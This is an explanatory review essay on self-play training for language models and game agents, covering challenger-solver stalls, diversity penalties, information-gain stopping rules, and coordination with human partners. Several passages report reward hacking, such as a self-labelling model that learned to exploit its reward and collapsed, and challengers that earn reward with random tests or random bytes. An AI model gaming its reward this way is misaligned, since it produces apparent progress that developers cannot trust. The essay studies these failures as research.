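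The solver can cause a stall as well. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common training method, its attempts at each theorem became almost identical. It then proved most theorems either every time or never, which left the challenger with almost no reward to learn from. Self-play with CISPO reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. Their preferred method, which kept the attempts varied, trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proves at most half the time.

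A more direct remedy would reward the challenger for the solver's progress. *INFUSER* (2026) rewards it when training on its questions improves the solver's performance on a chosen set of target problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards it when a new theorem would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to a verified proof of a related theorem. A random test or an endless multiplication should earn little under either method. But somebody still has to choose the targets, so these methods bring back a human decision about what is worth learning.

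### Repetition that looks like variety

R-Zero penalises its challenger for writing questions with similar wording in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty doesn't stop the challenger from reusing questions from earlier rounds, or from writing questions that use different words but require the same reasoning.

For example, one question might say that a farm's chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs, and ask for the number of rabbits. Another might say that a car park's motorbikes and cars number 10 and have 28 wheels, and ask for the number of cars. The two share few words, but both require the solver to work out

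x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28

and the answer to both is 4. A solver that can do the first learns almost nothing from the second.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it classified as repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent during training. Over the same period, R-Zero's own penalty for repetition fell, which would suggest that its questions were becoming more varied.

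Their alternative, R-Diverse, has a coding model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so the rabbits and the cars produce nearly the same code. R-Diverse then penalises the challenger if a question's code closely resembles the code for any single earlier question or for the earlier questions on average. The solver also trains again on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them.

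| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

On average across seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero lost nearly all of its improvement in two rounds with the smaller model, while R-Diverse kept improving. R-Zero lost much less with the larger model, so a sharp collapse is not inevitable. Removing the penalty based on earlier questions lowered R-Diverse's average score with the smaller model from 52.6 to 49.6. Comparing the wording of questions instead of their code lowered it from 52.6 to 50.5.

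GPT-4o still judged 53 per cent of R-Diverse's later questions to be repeats, down from 59 per cent, and five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would last. R-Zero's pseudo-labels also become less accurate as its questions get harder, and more variety does not solve this. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which training on majority answers at first improved both the model and its labels. With longer training, the model learned to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed.

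The code comparison suits mathematics, where a short program can capture most of the reasoning, but it would be much harder to apply to writing. Yu and colleagues expect a challenger without outside correction to favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. A solve rate can't show which tasks are missing when there is no program to mark the answers.

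### Can anyone tell when the learning has stopped?

Developers could avoid much of the damage if they knew when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested a possible warning sign. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measured how well it predicted the next round's text:

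information gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If the small model's average loss is 1.2 on the text it learned from and 1.5 on the new text, the gain is 0.3, and the new round contains patterns that the previous one did not. A gain of zero would mean the new round offered nothing unfamiliar. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, which measures how unpredictable each round's text is.

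In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began its main decline at round 9. Four common warning signs, including wording variety and reward spread, fluctuated without indicating trouble. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two consecutive rounds.

This could be a useful warning, but a high gain does not show that the new tasks are good. If a challenger switched to random strings of letters, the small model would predict them badly, so the gain would rise even though the solver learned nothing.

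Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, try to separate useful patterns from noise. They imagine the best description of the training data that a learner with limited size and computing time could find. It minimises

size of the model + average information the model fails to predict

The first part represents patterns that the learner can absorb and reuse, and the second is noise to that learner. A thousand copies of one question need only a tiny model and leave almost no noise. A thousand random numbers also need only a tiny model, because they contain no pattern, but they leave a lot of noise. The learner gains little from either set. Good practice data contains a lot of structure that the learner can discover with its computing power.

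Liu and colleagues argue that self-play can continue only if the amount of learnable structure grows from round to round. They propose three conditions:

1. Setting and checking tasks must remain easier than solving them, and the challenger and the verifier must improve along with the solver.
2. The model's size or thinking time must grow, so that it can absorb more complex patterns.
3. The system must look for outside information that suits its current weaknesses, instead of returning to a fixed collection.

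Their evidence for these conditions is limited. In a small experiment with Absolute Zero's three types of task, the estimated amount of learnable structure fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing. This fits their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a system meeting all three conditions would keep improving. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet widely validated the measure, and that learnable structure (which even a very long disjunction has) may be useless for the task at hand.

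### When theory guarantees continued growth

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that self-play can keep expanding what a solver knows under certain conditions. They picture mathematics as an infinite network in which each point is a theorem. A link joins two theorems if any solver of the relevant kind would have similar success on both. Their proof makes five assumptions:

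1. Training starts from a set of theorems with known proofs.
2. A solver that trains on enough proved theorems of some kind can prove nearly all theorems of that kind, each with at least a fixed chance of success, p.
3. The solver's chances of proving two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The challenger can find every theorem linked to a given one.
5. Every finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it.

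In each round, the challenger takes a random step from a known theorem to a linked one. By the third assumption, a solver that proves the first theorem with probability p proves the second with probability at least p/2, so it will probably find a proof after a reasonable number of attempts. The system discards theorems that are too hard and adds the others to the training data.

The fifth assumption is what allows the growth to continue. For a challenger that chooses evenly among the available links, it requires a number κ such that, for every finite group,

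total links of all its theorems ≤ κ × links that leave the group

Here the total counts a link inside the group twice, once for each end. Let ε be the share of the training theorems on which the solver falls short of p. The number of theorems it can prove then grows at least in proportion to

[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

where t is the number of rounds. This expression grows if ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

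For example, suppose every theorem has three links and the network branches like a tree, with no loops. If each theorem's links are counted separately, a connected group of n theorems has 3n links, and n + 2 of them leave the group, so κ can be 3. Growth is then guaranteed if the solver falls short on fewer than about 5.6 per cent of its training theorems. If it falls short on 1 per cent, the guaranteed growth is about 10 per cent a round, so the number doubles every seven or eight rounds.

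Now suppose the theorems form a single line, each linked only to the one before and the one after. A stretch of n theorems has 2n links in total, but only two lead out of it. The ratio is n, which grows without limit, so no value of κ works. A challenger that sets only longer and longer multiplications moves along such a line. It can always find a new task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the rapid growth that a branching network allows.

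Nobody knows whether real mathematics branches enough to meet the fifth assumption, or whether a language model could reliably find all the linked theorems. The third assumption is also hard to meet, since a small change to a theorem can make it much harder to prove. The guarantee applies to a challenger that explores at random and keeps what the solver can prove, so it does not depend on competition between the two.

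Even exponential growth doesn't guarantee variety, because a solver could learn to prove many nearly identical arithmetic statements. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of something the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's theorems are all in the same part of the network and the other's are spread across two parts, the second solver has more new theorems within a few steps. To increase this count, they propose a challenger that favours linked theorems leading to different parts of the network.

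## Can training start with no human data at all?

Chen and Li prove that growth is possible starting from a set of theorems that already have proofs. Self-play for language models usually starts with much more, a base model trained on human text. "Data-free" in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* and "zero data" in Absolute Zero mean only that the self-play needs no new examples. The model in *Language Self-Play*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions.

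Training without any human data would mean starting from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did. Researchers disagree about what self-play adds to a base model, so it is unclear how much a language model would lose by starting this way.

### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

In most of these systems the solver learns by reinforcement learning with a verifier, so research on that method bears on self-play even when people wrote the tasks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether it lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

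pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem one time in fifty. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is over 99 per cent. If training raises pass@1 to 50 per cent, pass@256 hardly changes. The model has become far more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved within 256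 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. A model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, however, did beat its base model, no matter how many attempts each was allowed. This is discouraging for self-play because the new ability came from a teacher's demonstrations.

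Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion by examining a model's internal activity. Simple classifiers that read this activity detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 reinforcement learning checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, so the training had not made the model's internal representation of mistakes any clearer. However, the model's pass@256 rose slightly, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, instead of falling.

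### Why a falling score can hide new abilities

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the usual training method lowers pass@256 whether or not the model learns anything new. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

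During the same kind of training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, their method could learn from these problems because it gave each wrong answer a reward of −1.

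Human demonstrations may be part of the problem. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent and also raised pass@32. Pass@32 fell only when the researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Demonstrations cannot fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments.

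Bansal and colleagues' results still show that the method depends heavily on pretraining. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the method was less effective on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining made reinforcement learning much more effective on those problems, but a model four times larger gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original.

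### What the base model has to contain

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability it shows after reinforcement learning is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models entirely on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided the training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range.

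The model also needed to see some problems in a given setting during pretraining. The same arithmetic can describe animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When problems in one of these settings made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skill to that setting. One per cent was enough, even though those examples were of the simplest kind.

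Much of the dispute is about whether "ability" means a single step or a whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions by making the simpler steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each right 60 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the long problem about one time in eight, even though it has learned no new step.

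Evidence from inside models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end.

A model that has mastered the individual steps may still need examples of how to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that some small models could perform every step reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest number of examples that combined the steps allowed reinforcement learning to start improving them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with larger models, using a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems in each of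 three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but pretraining on human games still helps a model that works like a language model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained such models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the models to play correct moves they had almost never played before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

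The replies to Yue and colleagues make a good case that practice can extend what a model can do, but all of these models already had some ability before they practiced. Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models at present, because a random network would almost never earn a reward. A network that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts.

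### Two random networks and a universal machine

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this obstacle by replacing pretraining itself with self-play. The solver predicts a sequence one byte at a time, so it gets useful feedback from the first byte and does not have to find a right answer by luck.

The system consists of a challenger and a solver, which the paper calls the generator and the learner. Both are small transformers with random settings. Each round has four steps:

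1. The challenger writes a batch of short programs.
2. A simulated computer runs each program and records the bytes it prints.
3. The solver trains to predict each byte from the bytes before it, using the ordinary pretraining loss.
4. The challenger receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like the best ones.

The batch also includes programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones, so that the challenger keeps exploring without forgetting what worked.

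The simulated computer is a universal machine, meaning it could run any program that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations of them. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a memory cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, producing 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even a challenger that picks instructions at random produces something for the solver to predict.

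### Why difficulty is the wrong reward

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the challenger for sequences that the solver found hard to predict. But one of the machine's instructions reads a random byte, so the challenger could write a program that prints only random bytes. These are as hard to predict as possible, and the solver learns nothing from them. Rewarding medium difficulty would not help either, since the challenger could mix in just enough random bytes to reach it, much like the random tests that Wei and colleagues describe.

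Their reward instead measures whether a sequence would push the solver's settings in the direction in which they have recently been moving:

reward = | g · P(θ_half − θ_now) |

Here θ_now is the solver's current settings and θ_half is its settings halfway through the training so far. The gradient g measures how changing each setting would change the loss on the new sequence, and P scales each setting by the current size of its training steps.

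Suppose the solver has only two settings and P makes no difference. Since the halfway point, the first setting has risen by 3 and the second has not changed. A new sequence that would raise the first by 2 and the second by 1 scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. A sequence the solver has already learned would barely move either setting, so it scores almost nothing. Random bytes might raise the first by 0 and the second by 5, which scores 3 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0. The researchers expect the effects of useful patterns to add up in the settings over many rounds, and the effects of noise to cancel out.

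By round 512, the challenger had found programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. When the researchers drew 164 million programs at random, equivalent to more than 100,000 rounds, they found none of these sequences.

### How well does the solver predict human data?

The researchers tested the solvers on text, pictures, sound and other data that neither network had trained on. They measured the loss in bits per byte, which is the average of −log₂ P(correct byte). Lower scores are better, and assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8. The table gives the results for solvers with 1 million parameters.

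| Source of the training programs | Web text | Images | 8-bit audio | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Self-play with rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 | 2.50 |
| Random programs, no challenger | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 | 3.02 |

Self-play clearly beats training on a fixed distribution of random programs, which also improved much more slowly as compute increased. When the rewards were shuffled (middle row), so that the challenger could no longer tell which programs had earned them, self-play kept about three-quarters of its advantage over random programs on text and just over a third on images. Choosing useful programs therefore matters, but other parts of the system, such as reusing and altering earlier programs, may account for much of the gain on text.

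To see how the loss falls as computing C increases, Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes, all below 25 million parameters, and fitted

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor that the loss approaches, and the loss approaches it faster when α is larger. The paper compares its values of α with those from earlier studies of models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | α for self-play | α for direct training |
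|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

Ten times as much computing removes about 25 per cent of the loss above the floor on text and about 63 per cent on DNA. A model can therefore steadily improve at predicting English without ever training on it. But a larger α doesn't make self-play the better method, because self-play also has a higher floor. The earlier studies also used different models and datasets.

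The losses are still much higher than those of ordinary language models. A loss of 5.34 on web text is like giving the correct byte a probability of 1 in 40, while small language models trained on web text typically have a loss of around 1, which is like a probability of 1 in 2. Even a simple table of English character frequencies would achieve a lower loss than 5.34. Larger self-play models do better, but according to the fitted curve, going from 5.34 to 1 would take about 800,000 times as much computing even if E were zero.

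The researchers never trained the networks on human data, but they chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which gave the lowest loss on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this leaked a limited amount of information about that data into the experiment.

Self-play may be more useful as preparation for human data than as a substitute for it. After self-play, Cowsik and colleagues trained a 24.4-million-parameter solver directly on images, and it needed 28 per cent fewer tokens than a randomly initialised network. On environmental sounds, it needed 35 per cent fewer. These figures exclude the computing used for self-play, and most of the solver's advantage in loss had disappeared by the end of training.

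### What a universal machine cannot generate

Cowsik and colleagues explain the high floor by dividing what a model learns from data into two kinds. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, appears in many kinds of data. Contingent information is specific to one world, such as the spelling of a word or the date of a battle. Their proposed formula is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

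where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it and D_u is the amount of universal structure. A, B and C are constants here. Self-play can keep increasing D_u, but D_c stays where it is. The formula is a hypothesis that fits the results, and the experiments do not measure the two quantities separately.

A comparison with hand-designed data is consistent with this. The researchers also trained models on text from random grammars, which have the nested structure of language but none of its words. These models predicted text and code better than the self-play models did, but the self-play models were much better on images, music and speech. Choosing data with a structure suited to the subject requires human knowledge, and on text that knowledge helped more than the challenger's search.

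Cowsik and colleagues accept that contingent facts must come from interaction with the world, so they do not present their method as a replacement for natural data.

### The case for learning from experience alone

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people is reaching its limits and that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions in the world. A model trained on the writing of an age that explained nature through spirits would give the same explanations, and only observations could correct it. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to depend on what happens after an action, rather than on a person's guess about whether it will turn out well. They expect experience to outgrow human data, which is a weaker claim than saying that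 systems can do without human data from the start.

Silver has since bet that training can start without human data. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and describes this as Europe's largest seed investment ever. Three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, which relied heavily on human games.

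Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, according to its statement in the press release *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pretraining or imitation and could rediscover language, science and mathematics. They cite the rise in playing strength from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, but part of that rise came from a better network.

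Ineffable has given no evidence yet that the approach works beyond games. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from Ineffable. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result was November 2027, with about an even chance that the result would involve games or simulated environments.

Experience could answer part of the objection about facts. A system with a thermometer, for example, can measure a melting point. But words are conventions among people. A group of artificial agents that needed to cooperate might well invent a language, but they would have no reason to invent English. To learn English, or most of history, they would have to listen to people or read what people wrote, and their "experience" would then include human data.

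Learning from experience is also different from self-play, and Sutton is sceptical of worlds that a machine makes for itself. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and his cofounder at the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a challenger that sets tasks inside a fixed simulation will eventually run out of useful ones.

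### Robot soccer after human data

Companies that need a working product have less reason to give up human data. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned soccer by self-play, but only after its base model, S1, was pretrained on human videos, sensor-glove recordings, simulation and data from robots that humans controlled remotely. Skild AI says that this kind of pretraining leaves a model "capped at human capability", and presents self-play as the way to go beyond that.

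In a physics simulator, the model played against recent versions of itself. Its only objective was to score. It could barely walk during the first few simulated months, but it later learned to stand up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. Nobody wrote separate rewards for these skills. After 140 simulated years, the company transferred the trained model to a physical robot and filmed it in a match.

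The transfer is impressive, because skills learned in a simulator often fail on real hardware. But Skild AI gives no match scores and does not compare the robot with other soccer robots or with human players, so it is too early to say that self-play has taken the model beyond the level of its human data. It is also unclear how much that data helped, since a model that can barely walk seems to have learned little from it that was useful for soccer. Skild AI does not report training a second copy from random settings, which would have helped answer this.

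## Can self-play teach a system to work with people?

A soccer robot that has practised only with copies of itself might beat a person and still be a poor teammate for one. The minimax guarantee covers any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but a teammate has to know how people play. If the robot passes to where a copy of itself would run and the person runs somewhere else, the pass achieves nothing.

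The guarantee fails because cooperative games often have many equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, but two drivers heading toward each other will crash if they learned different conventions. Cooperative self-play also gives a system little reason to explore alternatives. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that once two cooperating copies have found a convention that works, neither gains by trying another, whereas opponents keep looking for ways to exploit each other.

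### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they get a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

Partners that train together soon agree on one of the nine levers that pay 1. They settle on that lever by chance, so two systems from separate training runs match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the lever that pays 0.9, but ordinary self-play avoids it because two copies of the same system can score 1 by agreeing on any of the others.

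Other-Play changes the goal of training to

maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the score of a pair of strategies and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Here φ can shuffle the nine levers that pay 1, but it cannot swap any of them with the odd one. A system that always pulls lever 3 now meets a partner who pulls each of the nine equally often, so it scores 0.11. A system that pulls the odd lever always meets a partner who does the same. The odd lever would remain the better choice even if it paid only 0.12.

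Hu and colleagues prove that when one developer uses this rule, the other cannot do better with a different one. But the proof assumes that the levers have no labels or positions that both sides recognise. Two people might well both choose the first lever in the row, for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

### Private codes in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi makes the same problem harder. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and they have to play the cards of each colour in order. They can give hints from a limited supply, and each hint identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game.

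Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and compared how well the agents played with their training partners and with one another. The extra task in the table is predicting whether a card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
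| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play developed private codes. One agent would hint at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play discourages such codes by shuffling the names of the colours differently for each player, so no single colour can carry its own secret meaning. Some agents still developed a code in which a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card".

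The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The teams scored an average of 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Twenty games with each agent is a small test, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3.

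The self-play agent scored 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. So machines that cooperate well with one another can still be bad partners for people.

Other-Play also requires someone to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. This is easy in Hanabi, but Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding such symmetries automatically is computationally hard.

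### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison, because it has a competitive version for two players and a full version in which players need allies. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and one player's unit can support another's attack. In the "no-press" variant they cannot send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

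Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used no human data to train a program called DORA for each version of Diplomacy. In the two-player version, it averaged 87 per cent of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player version, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, each player would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games.

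| One program | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA is not simply a weak player. Each program seems to depend on conventions that the others don't follow, and even two runs of DORA settled on different ones. Self-play that started from human games reached conventions that worked much better with human-like players.

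In a second paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept self-play close to human conventions throughout training. Their program, Diplodocus, plans each turn by simulating all seven players over and over. After many repetitions, a simulated player chooses each move with a probability roughly proportional to

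τ(move) × exp(Q(move) / λ)

Here τ is the probability that a person would choose the move, according to a model trained on human games, and Q is the move's average score in the simulation. A higher λ gives more weight to human habits. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B's Q is 0.1 higher. The simulated player then chooses B 23 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01.

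Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values, so some play much as people do and others play more ruthlessly. It then chooses its own move with a low λ. This lets it account for human conventions without copying human mistakes.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six people. The two versions averaged scores of 27 and 26 per cent over 50 games each, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but its lead over DORA is convincing.

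Starting from human games was not enough. A program that first imitated people and then trained without a penalty for departing from human play drifted away from it and scored 15 per cent in a mixed group of programs, compared with 28 and 29 per cent for the versions of Diplodocus. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, but mainly to help it find good strategies.

Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, played the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. Self-play helped with its strategy, which used planning of this kind, but its language model learned to negotiate in English from messages in human games. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

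### An offer that only a copy would accept

People may also have different goals from the copies a self-play system trains against. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that with 100 coins, a responder who cares only about money should accept a single coin. The proposer should therefore offer 1 and keep 99. Two selfish copies could settle on this split, and neither could gain by changing its strategy.

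Human responders often reject low offers. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that people usually offer 40 to 50 per cent and that responders reject about half of offers below 20 per cent. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) cites a 90 per cent rejection rate for offers of 10 per cent. At that rate, a proposer who offers people 10 of 100 coins would earn 9 on average. An offer of 40 coins would earn 54 if people accepted it nine times in ten. The best strategy against a copy therefore does very badly against people.

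Self-play can also lead to fair splits. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two simple learning agents played the game repeatedly, taking turns as proposer. When the agents gave enough weight to past experience and future rewards, fair splits became common, though some pairs settled on selfish ones. The result depends on settings the developer chooses, and only evidence about people can show which settings produce human-like behaviour.

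### When a shared language drifts

The meanings of words are conventions too. In 2017, Kottur and colleagues had two agents exchange symbols about an object that only one of them could see, and rewarded both when the other identified it. The agents scored nearly perfectly, but most of the languages they invented were impossible for people to interpret. The languages became closer in structure to human language only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

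Training on human language first doesn't solve the problem. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes an experiment with two translation models that had already learned from human text. The first translated a sentence into an intermediate language, the second translated the result into a third language, and training rewarded both for the quality of the final translation. The intermediate language drifted far from human usage. Requiring natural-sounding sentences would help only with grammar, because the first model could still write "the cat is asleep" about a dog if the second had learned to translate "cat" as the word for "dog".

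A high score can hide this kind of drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), a sender described objects and a receiver had to reconstruct them. Description accuracy and reconstruction success both started at around 65 per cent. Ordinary reward training improved both, but success ended higher than accuracy, so the receiver must have reconstructed some objects correctly from wrong descriptions.

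One remedy is to limit what self-play can change. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a language model trained on human text writes several candidate messages, and the reward is used only to learn which one to send. Of the methods the paper tested, this one worked best with human listeners. It keeps the speaker from inventing its own code, but also from sending a useful message that the language model never suggests.

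### Practising with many partners in many kitchens

Researchers who want to avoid human data can vary the training partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, in which several agents first learn by self-play from different random starting points. The system saves copies of them at different stages of training, and a final agent learns to work with all the copies. The different starting points produce different conventions, and the early copies stand in for less skilled partners.

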